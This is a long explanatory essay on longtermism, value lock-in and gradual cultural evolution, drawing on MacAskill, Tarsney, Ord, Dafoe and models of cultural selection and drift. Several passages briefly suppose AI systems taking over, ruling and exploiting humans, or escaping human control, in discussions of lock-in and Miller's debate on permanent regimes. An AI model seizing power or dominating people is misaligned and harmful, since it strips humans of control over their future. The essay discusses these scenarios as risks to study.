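# Avoiding lock-in and the long-run future: can gradual cultural evolution settle the outcome anyway?

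## What do lock-in, value drift and cultural selection mean?

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. Longtermists usually argue that future people matter morally as much as present ones, that there may be a great many of them, and that people now can affect how those lives go. Much of their effort goes into reducing existential risk, which Nick Bostrom defines as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Assadi, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*). Human extinction is the clearest example. A permanent tyranny would also qualify, and so might a takeover by AI systems or the early fixing of one mistaken set of values for all later generations.

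Each of these is an event, or a short run of events, that people can try to prevent. But societies also change when nothing decisive happens. Languages lose words, religions gain and lose followers, and couples want two children where their great-grandparents wanted six. Over thousands of years, changes like these might leave a civilisation with values that nobody picked. Guive Assadi calls one version of this an evolutionary future, a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. This could happen even if the world avoided every disaster in the previous paragraph.

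### Lock-in and path dependence

William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism at length, compares present society to molten glass, which can be reshaped while it is hot but keeps its shape once it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on an academic blog, identifies the claims behind this comparison as that society is fairly plastic at present, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity. MacAskill uses "lock-in" to mean the rigid condition.

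*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in more exactly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do almost all human work as well as people or more cheaply.) A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain after it, so that far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. Global value lock-in is the special case where the feature is the values of powerful actors. Suppose that before a war ten value systems each have a fair chance of guiding the dominant powers a million years later, and that after the war only two do. Lock-in has happened, even though either of the two could still win.

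MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows, but he is uneasy about the word "lock-in". It suggests that change is impossible, which isn't true of some of the cases that worry him most. Rulers who shape society to their liking may be able to change their minds a century later but never do so, and the result for everyone else is the same as if they couldn't.

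Defining lock-in as any state of society that very probably persists does not help much, because the definition then depends on what counts as persisting. A loose standard includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one leaves out a society that can never escape a cycle of boom and bust, because that society is always changing. The definition also misses turning points, such as MacAskill's example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives. Government might change a great deal afterwards in either case, but the expected value of the far future could still differ depending on which country became dominant.

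He therefore takes persistent path dependence as the central concept. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. It is persistent, in his sense, if the effect also lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation and changes the expected value of the far future. Lock-in is then just a large amount of predictable path dependence. There is no sharp boundary between it and smaller amounts, because there is no set threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" fall.

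The suppression of Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, is a small historical example. Pope Innocent III's Albigensian Crusade set out to eradicate the sect between 1209 and 1229, and killed about 200,000 Cathars by MacAskill's figure. Whether the region would keep a Cathar church was still undecided in 1200, but by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. It is much less clear whether this will make any difference ten thousand years from now, and such doubts underlie the objection that nearly all effects of present action "wash out".

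### Value drift, cultural evolution and selection

Value drift is a gradual change, which nobody chose as a whole, in the values that guide a society. For example, each generation of parents may have slightly fewer children than the last, because of rents, schooling or later marriage, and their children grow up thinking the smaller family is normal. After a century the norm for family size would have moved a long way, though no parliament or couple set out to change it. Value drift can have any cause, and it may be random or head steadily one way.

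The study of cultural evolution offers an explanation of why values change. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats as typical Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning. This includes values and norms as well as recipes and grammar. Cultural evolution is change in how common these items are as they vary, pass from person to person and spread at different rates.

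The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?* uses the past tense of "to chide" as its example. Some people say "chid" and others say "chided", and learners copy what they hear. If "chided" is easier to remember, more learners end up using it. In books from the last two hundred years, "chided" has become more common and "chid" rarer.

People learn from parents, teachers, peers and books, and they are selective about whom and what they copy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on cultural evolution describes regular biases towards prestigious people, the majority of one's own group, information about social relationships, and emotionally striking material. According to the entry, social scientists of the early twentieth century turned away from evolutionary ideas partly because they took evolution to mean inevitable progress along fixed stages. The modern theory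 does not imply such progress, and a value that spreads need not be a better value.

Cultural selection is the part of cultural evolution in which some variants become more common because they, or the people and groups that hold them, are better at spreading. "Chided" would spread because it is memorable. A religion can spread through its members instead. Suppose two religions start out the same size and all children keep their parents' faith, but couples in the first raise three children on average and couples in the second raise two. After ten generations the first has about 58 times as many members as the second (1.5 multiplied by itself ten times), even though nobody has converted or compared the two doctrines. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes a passage from MacAskill's book that includes population growth among the ways one culture can outcompete another.

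Some scholars doubt that "selection" is the right word here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin deny that culture contains anything analogous to biological reproduction and natural selection, and they complain that the analogy leaves out power relations and the particular histories of groups. Defenders answer that ideas need not copy themselves as genes do, and that a selectional explanation requires only variation, resemblance over time, and some variants becoming more common because they fit local demands better. This minimal notion is enough to raise the worry about the long-run future, but it doesn't show that selection would always push values the same way, since local demands can change.

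### Random drift and attractors

Frequencies also change by luck. Random drift is change through chance in copying, with no variant favoured. A standard model from genetics, the Wright–Fisher model, puts selection and chance side by side, and Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, apply it to words. Let x be the share of speakers' usage that goes to one of two forms. In the next round of copying, each of N new copies is of that form with probability

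g = x / (x + (1 − x)e⁻ˢ),

where s is the strength of selection. If s is zero, g equals x, and any change comes from the luck of a finite sample. If s is positive, the odds of the form (its share divided by its rival's) grow on average by a factor of eˢ each round. The number N sets the size of the chance fluctuations, and for a language it reflects such things as the size of the speech community and how often people meet the word.

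When s is 0.1 and each form has 50% of usage, selection adds about 2.5 percentage points to the favoured form in one round. When N is 100, the typical change from chance is 5 points, so chance hides the effect of selection over one or two rounds. Over more rounds, the changes from chance partly cancel, while those from selection add up. With selection alone, the favoured form would go from 10% of usage to 90% in about 44 rounds.

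A steady-looking trend is not by itself evidence of selection. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, show that when researchers group data by period, as they must with old texts, chance alone can produce the same S-shaped curve that linguists had often accepted as a sign that speakers preferred the new form. They then tested 36 English verbs with two past tenses in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They could reject chance at the usual 5% level for six verbs, and in four of those the irregular form was gaining, as in "snuck" for "sneaked". If only chance were at work, 36 tests at that level would still give about two false alarms, so the evidence on any single verb is modest. The evidence for the pattern across all 36 is stronger. Guerrero Montero and colleagues reanalysed these verbs with a method that handles rare forms and strong selection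 better, and also found some becoming irregular.

The use of "do" in English questions may have spread by random drift. English speakers once said "Asked you a question?" and now say "Did you ask a question?". Ahern and colleagues could not reject chance as the cause of this change, but they detected selection in negative statements ("You did not ask"). They suggest that "do" became common in questions by luck and that speakers then extended it elsewhere for consistency. If so, chance determined what selection later acted on, which is path dependence within a gradual process. Failing to reject chance does not prove it, as research on first names illustrates. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, early studies found names, dog breeds and song charts consistent with random copying, but later work using other statistics challenged those findings. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues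 (2012) concluded in *You Name It* that names rise and fall almost entirely through deterministic forces, although the distribution of name frequencies at any one time looks like drift.

"Drift" has several meanings in this literature. Some linguists use it for change in a consistent direction, nearly the opposite of the sense above. The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" for shared norms becoming maladaptive when selection among cultures is weak, while the Cultural Evolution Society uses the same phrase for change that happens by chance.

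An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a process moves towards from many different starting points, as a ball released anywhere on the side of a valley ends up at the bottom. The retelling of folktales is a cultural example. Tellers forget some details and add others, and because their memories work alike, their versions cluster around one that is easy to remember. The entry on cultural attractors in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts this with selection. In selection, listeners choose the most memorable version to repeat, whereas in attraction, each listener rebuilds whatever version they heard into a more memorable one. Both can happen at once. Cultural attractors can also appear, shift and vanish as circumstances change, so we can't tell from one that exists today where a culture will be in ten thousand years.

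### Stopping, converging and wandering

Hanson objects that MacAskill's book uses "value lock-in" for two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition in a stable environment gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Both may end with values that no longer change. A third possibility is that values never settle.

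In the kind of takeover Hanson describes, the winner's values at that date become everyone's and stop changing. A different winner would have meant different values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in fits this case well because there is a clear before and after.

Convergence is harder to fit into the definition of lock-in. Values may keep changing for thousands of years and still be heading for a predetermined outcome, one that does not depend on where they began. An observer who understood the process would never have been very uncertain about the outcome, so their uncertainty would never fall sharply and no lock-in would occur. The outcome would still be as settled as under any dictator, and preventing every lock-in event would not change it.

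Values may also keep changing without ever settling, because new ideas keep appearing and the environment keeps changing which of them succeed. In that case, neither anyone's present values nor an attractor controls the far future. The changes can still be limited, as in a society that cycles forever through the same few regimes and so has lost most of its possible futures.

### The claim that avoiding lock-in is enough

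MacAskill writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded and exploratory values over parochial ones. In the same passage, which Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes, he adds that removing the risk of value lock-in altogether "is even better". It is a short step from there to the thought that a world without lock-in can look after itself. That thought needs three premises:

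1. Without lock-in, values stay open to revision.
2. Open revision tends towards good values, or at least not away from them.
3. Nothing else settles the outcome.

The whole claim is stronger than MacAskill's own view. He rejects the third premise for a world without regulation, where he says "the forces of cultural evolution would dictate how the future goes". But anyone who plans to stop worrying once the decisive dangers are past would have to believe all three premises.

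Evidence on premise 1 concerns persistence. It includes how long religions, constitutions and regimes have lasted, what ended them, and whether technology could remove the usual causes of turnover, such as the deaths of rulers. How people behave when they are free to revise their values is also relevant, because a habit of copying the majority can preserve a group's norms without enforcement.

The relevant evidence for premise 2 is the history of moral change under relatively free discussion and experiments on how argument and reflection affect people's views. MacAskill names reason, reflection and empathy as the most important means of moral improvement, while Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in value change so far. Facts alone cannot settle premise 2, because it also requires a standard of good values. The approval of later generations is a poor standard, because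 they might approve of whatever values they grew up with.

To assess premise 3, we need mathematical models of when a process reaches the same end from different starting points, and comparative history, especially of societies that developed without contact with one another. Figures on births, conversion and conquest also help, because they show which values are spreading and how. Institutions complicate all of this evidence. The Crooked Timber post on plasticity objects that MacAskill thinks in terms of cultural evolution but neglects institutions as selection mechanisms that can preserve a plurality of values. If institutions can do that, the values that spread under one set of laws and customs may fail under another.

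## Does the longtermist focus on extinction and lock-in leave out slow change?

Longtermists concentrate on a few decisive events partly because most actions seem to matter less over time. A new school in a poor town changes the lives of its pupils, and perhaps of their children. But after a thousand years of wars, migrations and other people's projects, the town will probably be what it would have been without the school. According to the wash-out objection, the effects of nearly everything people do eventually fade like this, so nobody can predictably improve the far future. Human extinction looks like the exception, since it would still make a difference in a million years. Someone who accepts both points will try to keep humanity alive, but won't try to influence how good its distant future is.

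Tarsney gives several reasons to be pessimistic about prediction in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022). Political and economic experts often forecast little better than chance, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Societies may also be chaotic, so that tiny differences now lead to large, unforeseeable ones later. There are few historical cases of people foreseeing the effects of their choices even a few centuries ahead, though Tarsney allows that the founders of family fortunes may be an exception.

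### How fast does a difference fade?

Tarsney models attempts to make a persistent difference. Someone tries to bring about a state of the world, S, that is better than its absence. S could be the survival of civilisation, a constitutional right or a better set of values. The attempt matters in the long run only if S would last and the world would otherwise have gone on without it. If a cruel custom would have died out in a century anyway, abolishing it today gains only a century, however secure the abolition is.

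The far future begins 1,000 years from now in the model, at t = 0. An intervention raises the probability that the world is in state S at that date by an amount p. From then on, events that nullify the difference arrive at a constant average rate of r per year. Some of them end S where it exists, and others produce S where it was missing. If S is the survival of civilisation, a later catastrophe would end it, and the evolution of another intelligent species could replace it. After either kind of event, the state of the world no longer depends on what it was at t = 0. The probability that no such event has happened by time t is e⁻ʳᵗ. If S is worth v per year, and T is the last date at which it could matter, the expected benefit is

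p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e⁻ʳᵗ dt = p × v × (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ) / r.

When T is much longer than 1/r, this is very close to p × v / r, and the difference lasts 1/r years on average. At r = 0.001 a year, that is 1,000 years. The chance that the difference lasts more than 1,000 years is 37%, falling to below 1% for 5,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 years. The result is therefore almost the same whether civilisation has ten thousand years ahead of it or five hundred million.

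Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a global health programme with spending it on reducing existential risk. He credits the health programme with 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. He assumes that the same money spent on existential risk raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. He values civilisation on Earth at 600,000 units a year, and works out the benefit both for a civilisation that stays on Earth and for one that spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The table gives the value of spending the money on existential risk, so a figure above 1 means that this does more good than the health programme.

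| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average duration of the difference | Value if civilisation stays on Earth | Value if it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

On Earth, dividing r by ten multiplies the benefit by ten. With space settlement, it can multiply the benefit by ten thousand, because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time and a longer-lasting difference reaches more of them. Reducing existential risk beats the health programme if r is below about 0.000135 with space settlement, or below 0.000000012 on Earth.

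Nobody knows r, and the smallest plausible values contribute most to the expected duration. Suppose someone is 90% confident that r is 0.001 and assigns the other 10% to r being 0.000001. The expected duration is then about 101,000 years, almost all of it from the less likely value. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection for people who simply maximise expected value, but that the argument may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

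He also suggests that r is higher for changes to values and institutions than for survival, because later generations can undo such changes, or make the same improvements themselves if we fail to. Cultural evolution could do either. The model therefore includes slow change, but only as something that cancels people's efforts. It also assumes that the nullifying events are independent of the agent's choices, so it can't represent an attempt to slow or redirect cultural change, which would alter r.

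An example in one of Tarsney's footnotes shows that slow change does not always cancel an improvement. Suppose the quality of a society's moral values follows a random walk, moving one step up or down in each period with equal probability. An intervention that moves the society from +2 to +3 raises its expected position at every later date by one step, even though the society will not stay at +3. Suppose instead that values have a resting point, and that a tenth of their distance from it disappears each century. The same one-step gain then shrinks to about a third of a step after a thousand years and to almost nothing after ten thousand. Constant change therefore erases the expected benefit only if something pulls values back. In that case, the resting point largely determines how good the far future is, and longtermists have a strong reason to find out where it is.

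### MacAskill's case that some effects will last

MacAskill answers the objection with the concept of persistent path dependence. He looks for effects that are contingent, predictably good or bad for the far future, and about as persistent as those of extinction. He thinks several events likely to occur in our lifetimes would have such effects.

He first questions whether extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing human extinction would then mainly change who lives here. For someone who expects all these civilisations to be equally good, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first seemed. AI takeover is a harder case for the sceptic,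 because an AI civilisation would probably keep growing. Anyone who thinks takeover is bad in the long run must judge one civilisation better than another, which is the sort of judgement the wash-out objection was supposed to rule out.

The obvious evidence against lasting effects is that civilisation has always kept changing. Forethought compares this to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. So far, rulers have died, failed to control their successors' values, and faced rivals, rebellions and unexpected inventions. MacAskill thinks future technology could remove most of these causes of change.

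Rulers would not need that technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make a further 20 very probable, then use the 20 to make another 40 very probable. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It would undermine Tarsney's assumption of a constant r, because the regime becomes safer as it ages. If each of these terms carried a 10% risk of losing power, the regime would have a 17% chance of surviving 17 terms, or about 1.3 million years. If the 10% risk applied to every decade instead, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000.

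The argument works only if each term is long enough to secure one twice as long, and there is little historical evidence for that. MacAskill quotes examples from *What We Owe the Future* of rulers who tried to suppress rival values. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. The examples show that rulers often want to entrench their values, but Mary's lasted no longer than her reign. His most hopeful example is the founders of the United States, whose liberal values have persisted in modified form for over 250 years. Those values might last far longer if the country won a race to superintelligent AI and built them into institutions that AI enforced. That is possible, but it would depend on technology the founders could not have foreseen.

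MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. For example, if the future will be worth either 0 or 100 and the odds today are even, a one-third fall means that the odds move to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, by 2100. This estimate is a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. If he is right, two-thirds of the variance will remain. Later decisive events or slow change might account for it. Some of it might also come from ignorance, because an outcome that cultural evolution had already settled would still look uncertain to people who didn't understand the process.

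### Could any regime outlast evolution?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubts that any social order could be permanent in a species that reproduces. He argues that permanence on an evolutionary timescale would require tens of thousands of generations in which the oppressed never became better at resisting. As long as mutation, recombination and selection continue, any trait that helps people leave more descendants under the regime will spread, and the rulers will end up governing people with a different psychology. A dictator's plans for a permanent dynasty also usually fail within a few generations, because the shuffling of genes, poor choices of partner and regression to the mean change the ruling family too.

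People who answered him pointed out that technology changes much faster than genes. A government could engineer its subjects to be docile, decide who has children, or improve its surveillance faster than its subjects evolved ways around it. It could also abolish ageing, at least for its leaders. One answer used the animal body as a comparison. Its cells can mutate and become cancerous, yet multicellular organisms have kept control of their cells for hundreds of millions of years. Animals have changed enormously over that time, so one arrangement can persist while almost everything around it evolves.

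Miller replied that AI rulers would face a dilemma. If their values were fixed, they would be brittle, and the beings they exploited would eventually find a weakness. If their values could adapt, the regime would no longer be permanent. This dilemma leaves out a ruler that keeps its aims and changes only its methods. Another participant doubted that humans could evolve quickly enough to matter, and someone else suggested that people already run something like a totalitarian state for farm animals and could probably do so permanently. Miller answered that people will probably stop keeping the animals once they can grow meat without them. By the same reasoning, an AI that exploited humans would eventually find a more efficient substitute, and humans would then be in danger of extinction.

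Miller's objection works best against the idea that nothing at all would change, but lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it does not require that. He also assumes that selection would favour resistance, though it could favour obedience in a state that kills rebels before they have children. And a regime could do vast harm without being permanent. Miller asked for a plausible account of lock-in lasting more than a hundred generations, but even a hundred generations is about 2,500 years.

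If he is right, though, this is hardly reassuring about the far future. Tyrannies would fall because selection kept changing people's abilities and motives, and those changes would continue afterwards. If permanent lock-in is less likely for this reason, the long run depends more on how selection changes people.

### What longtermist authors say about slow change

Longtermist definitions of catastrophe can include gradual ones. *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord's book on existential risk, describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Besides extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation, Ord includes unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A society could reach such a state over ten thousand years or through a coup.

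Ord sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to an entry on dystopias at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, some inhabitants want an enforced dystopia, most want a desired one, and none want an undesired one. An undesired dystopia can exist because people fail to coordinate. The entry's example, from the writer Scott Alexander, is a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none can safely be the first to stop.

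This is the part of Ord's scheme closest to Assadi's evolutionary future. But Alexander's citizens are stuck in a fixed situation, while an evolutionary future keeps changing, and the changes may alter what people want. If its values shifted far enough, a society could become a dystopia that its members liked. Assadi observes that Ord discusses undesired dystopias only briefly and writes mainly about extinction. So Ord's scheme in *The Precipice* has a category for some of the possible results of slow change, but he writes little about the process.

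MacAskill discusses cultural evolution at much greater length in *What We Owe the Future*, where he remarks that it would dictate the future of a world without regulation. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, use the early Christians to illustrate his idea that values are malleable at first and rigid later. It may once have been an open question what Christians would think of infanticide or male circumcision, but their attitudes eventually became fixed for well over a millennium. This account includes gradual cultural change, but mostly as the stage before values become fixed.

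His 2025 essay gives slow change even less prominence. He describes competition between people, countries and ideologies as one of the things that have kept history moving, and thinks a global concentration of power might stop it. He even worries about losing one kind of slow change. If moral progress depends on new generations who do not simply inherit their elders' views, a society that could design its children's preferences might end that progress.

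MacAskill's optimism about the future also makes slow change easy to overlook. He argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake, so the best futures are much more likely than the worst. Persson and Savulescu reply that people do great harm by accident or as a side effect of helping themselves and those close to them, and that it is easier to wreck a working system than to keep it going. Competition can also lead to results that nobody wanted, since each party may give up something it values only because its rivals have.

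That is the mechanism behind value erosion, which Dafoe lists in *AI Governance* as one of four clusters of extreme risk from AI. The others are inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; war between great powers; and the failure to control AI systems. Value erosion can happen wherever something valuable trades off against success in a high-stakes contest. Safety is the usual example, because a developer in a race may cut corners on it, but Dafoe suggests that economic competition could also erode privacy, equality and sustainability. Suppose two countries have equal economies, and one gives up its citizens' privacy and gains 1% a year on the other as a result. After 300 years its economy will be about 20 times as large, unless the other country has copied it. Nobody in either country has to decide that privacy is worthless. In the long run, Dafoe thinks, ungoverned military and economic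 competition could spread whatever is best adapted to it and lock in poor values and forms of life. He cites Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) for an earlier account of how undirected evolution might end in dystopia.

Critics object that competition and new technology have accompanied long-term improvement in human life. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously get better after the adoption of farming. He suggests that life may have improved since the industrial revolution because machines made human labour more productive and national power came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could reverse this if it replaced human labour and left governments with less need for their citizens' support. This reply weakens the case for expecting a good future because the past two centuries went well, but it does not show that erosion would prevail. Institutions might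 still restrain competition, and Dafoe says that the mechanisms need much more study.

Longtermist writers have therefore paid some attention to slow change. Dafoe and Assadi make it a central subject, and Assadi names Alexander, Bostrom, Hanson, and Critch and Krueger among the relatively few others who have examined such futures at length. MacAskill treats it mostly as the background against which lock-in might happen. Ord mostly leaves it out, while Tarsney models how it could undo improvements but not the harm it might do.

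Dafoe offers one possible reason for the imbalance. A gradual danger should be easier to observe and manage than a sudden one, but its slowness may also keep it from attracting enough attention until the new values are entrenched. A more defensible reason for concentrating on sudden dangers is that people may have no good way to act on the slow ones. Assadi thinks value erosion may well be an existential risk, but he warns that reducing it could be intractable or create other serious risks. This could justify spending most of the available money and effort on pandemics, war and AI takeover, but it gives no reason to expect a good future once those dangers are past.

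## How can selection change a society's values when nobody decides to change them?

People decide whom to admire, how many children to have, where to live and whether to fight their neighbours. They seldom make these choices to change their society's values, but all of them affect which values the next generation learns. The first mathematical models of cultural transmission date from 1973, and *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (2024) traces much of the later theory to population genetics. The classic treatment is Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

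### Biased copying

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) point out in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that learners may try a behaviour and keep it if it benefits them, or avoid the effort of testing it by following a rule such as "copy the successful" or "copy the majority". These rules often work well. For example, a new farmer can copy a neighbour whose fields yield more without knowing why they do.

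People who copy the successful may also pick up habits that had nothing to do with the success. Suppose the richest merchants in a port owe their wealth to its harbour and happen to look down on manual work. Young people who want to be rich copy both the merchants' trading methods and their contempt for manual work. The contempt spreads even though it never made anyone rich and nobody set out to promote it.

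Which values spread in this way depends on who has prestige. Richerson and Boyd (2005), in *Not By Genes Alone*, describe prestige as a complex social construction. Some of it comes from personal charisma and some from office, and a person admired in one village may have no prestige in the next. They admit they have no idea how many kinds of prestige-based imitation there are.

Copying the majority has a different effect. In a simple model, each learner looks at three people chosen at random and adopts the view that most of them hold. If a share p of the population holds a norm, the share among the learners is

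p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last term is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. A norm that starts at 60% reaches 97% after five rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 3%. Two villages that began with slightly different majorities end up with opposite customs, and each will resist newcomers who bring the other's custom. Conformity explains why neighbouring societies can stay different, but not how a new norm starts. In experiments, adults (mostly students) tend to copy successful people when they can see how well others are doing, and to copy the majority when they can't.

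Some ideas also spread because they are easy to remember or hard to ignore. A frightening rumour about a minority may spread further than a dull correction, and a custom of avoiding that minority may spread with it. Traits can spread by social learning whether or not they benefit the people who hold them, and *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares this to the spread of a virus. Ideas can also change as people retell them, but this process is called attraction rather than selection.

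### Family size and migration

People can spread their values by being copied, even if they have no children. A celibate monk with a hundred pupils may pass on his values more widely than a father of ten. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission*, separates selection through biological fitness, where a trait spreads because its holders leave more descendants, from selection through cultural fitness, where it spreads because more people copy it. The two can work against each other. Richerson and Boyd, quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, give the example of beliefs that bring prestige and economic success and can spread even though they lower fertility.

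Selection through family size works only if children tend to keep their parents' values. Suppose the members of a small sect raise three children per couple and everyone else raises two, but a share d of the sect's children leave, and nobody joins. While the sect is small, the ratio of its members to everyone else changes by a factor of about 1.5 × (1 − d) each generation. The sect grows if fewer than a third of its children leave and shrinks if more do. The same Overcoming Bias post quotes Richerson and Boyd as reporting that, in several independent studies, cultural transmission within the family did not seem very important. If that is generally true, large families will spread values mainly in groups that also keep their children away from rival influences, as the Hutterites in North America do.

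Migration can spread a society's norms even when birth rates are the same everywhere. People usually move for safety or wages, but if they and their children adopt the customs of their new home, more people end up following those customs. If 5% of a poorer society's people left for a richer one each generation and adopted its norms, 36% of the poorer society's population would remain after 20 generations, or about 500 years. The leaders of the shrinking society may also copy foreign norms to stop people leaving. But if migrants keep their old customs, migration mixes the two cultures and reduces the differences between them that selection could act on.

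### How long selection takes

The same equation can describe the spread of a norm through copying, births or migration. Call someone in the next generation a successor of the person from whom they learn the norm or its alternative. Suppose that holders of the norm have 1 + s successors for every one that non-holders have. Then a share p becomes

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps),

and the odds, p / (1 − p), multiply by 1 + s. After t generations,

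odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ.

When s is small, eˢ is close to 1 + s, so this is almost the same as the model of competing word forms, where the odds grew by a factor of eˢ each round.

For a norm to go from 1% to 99% of a population, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. If the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s each round, this takes ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s) rounds.

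| Advantage per round (s) | Rounds needed | One round every 25 years | One round a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 924 | about 23,000 years | about 920 years |
| 0.1 | 96 | about 2,400 years | about 96 years |
| 0.5 | 23 | about 570 years | about 23 years |

The 25-year column fits values inherited from parents. An advantage of 0.5 is very large there. It would arise if couples with one set of values had three children each, other couples had two, and every child kept the family's values. The last column fits values copied among friends and colleagues, who can change their minds at any age.

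A century contains only four generations. For a norm passed from parents to children to spread from 10% to 90% of a society in that time, each holder would need to leave three times as many successors as each non-holder, every generation. When a society reverses a norm within a lifetime or two, differences in birth rates are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. People must have copied their peers or changed their minds for other reasons.

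With a 1% advantage per generation, on the other hand, a value would need about twice as long as people have farmed to spread from 1% to 99%. The advantage would also have to keep favoring the same value, because one that becomes an equal disadvantage half the time achieves almost nothing. Over a very long future, though, even tiny advantages could matter. With a 0.1% advantage (s = 0.001), the same rise takes about 230,000 years, less time than our species has existed.

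The early part of such a rise is easy to miss. At s = 0.1 with 25-year generations, a norm takes about 630 years to go from 1% to 10%. Most observers in that period would see a small minority with odd opinions. A survey of current values may therefore be a poor guide to which values will be common in 2,000 years.

All these dates depend on s, and nobody knows s for most of a society's values. Richerson and Boyd concede that how much each force matters in real cases is "scarcely known". Predicting that selection will make a value universal by some date requires an estimate of s and a reason to think s will stay about the same until then.

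### Separating selection from change in transmission

So far each successor has learned exactly what the previous person believed. Real learners misunderstand their teachers, argue with them and sometimes improve on them. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates these changes from selection. In words, the change in a population's average value is the effect of some people having more successors than others, plus the average difference between what people believe and what their successors learn from them. In symbols,

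Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

Here z is how strongly a person holds a value, w is that person's number of successors, and Δz is the successors' average z minus the person's own. A bar and E both mean an average over the population. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is positive if people who hold the value more strongly tend to have more successors. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds whether people copy values, reason about them or forget them.

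Suppose half the adults in a society rate obedience at 6 out of 10 and half rate it at 4, for an average of 5. The first half have an average of 1.2 successors each and the others 0.8. If the successors copied perfectly, the average rating would rise to 5.2, so selection contributes +0.2. But if young people always end up 0.3 below whoever taught them, transmission contributes −0.3, and the average falls to 4.9 even though selection favours obedience.

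Gradual change in a value is not enough to show that selection caused it. If parents always taught thrift but each generation of children turned out slightly less thrifty than their parents, thrift would eventually disappear, even if spendthrifts had no more children or imitators than thrifty people. Changing who gets copied would not stop this decline, so it would need a different remedy.

In Joseph Henrich's model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find. This selection raises average skill, but imperfect copying lowers it, because most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied. A larger group will usually have a better expert to copy. In a small, isolated group, the losses may exceed the gains, so that skills decline even though everyone still tries to copy the best. Henrich used the model to interpret the archaeological record of Tasmania. His example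 concerns technology, but a demanding moral tradition could decay in the same way if pupils rarely understood it as well as their teachers did.

### When chance outweighs selection

In a finite population, a norm favoured by selection can lose by chance. In the Wright–Fisher model, random drift usually outweighs selection if the norm's selective advantage, s, is smaller than about 1/N, where N is the effective number of people from whom others learn. An advantage of 1% therefore has little effect on whether a norm spreads in a band of 50 people with equal influence, but in a city of 100,000 a norm with the same advantage is very likely to prevail once it is reasonably common.

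N can be far smaller than the population. If a million people take their values from the same 50 preachers, chance may matter about as much as it would in the band of 50. One preacher's early death or unusual opinion could then shift the whole society's values.

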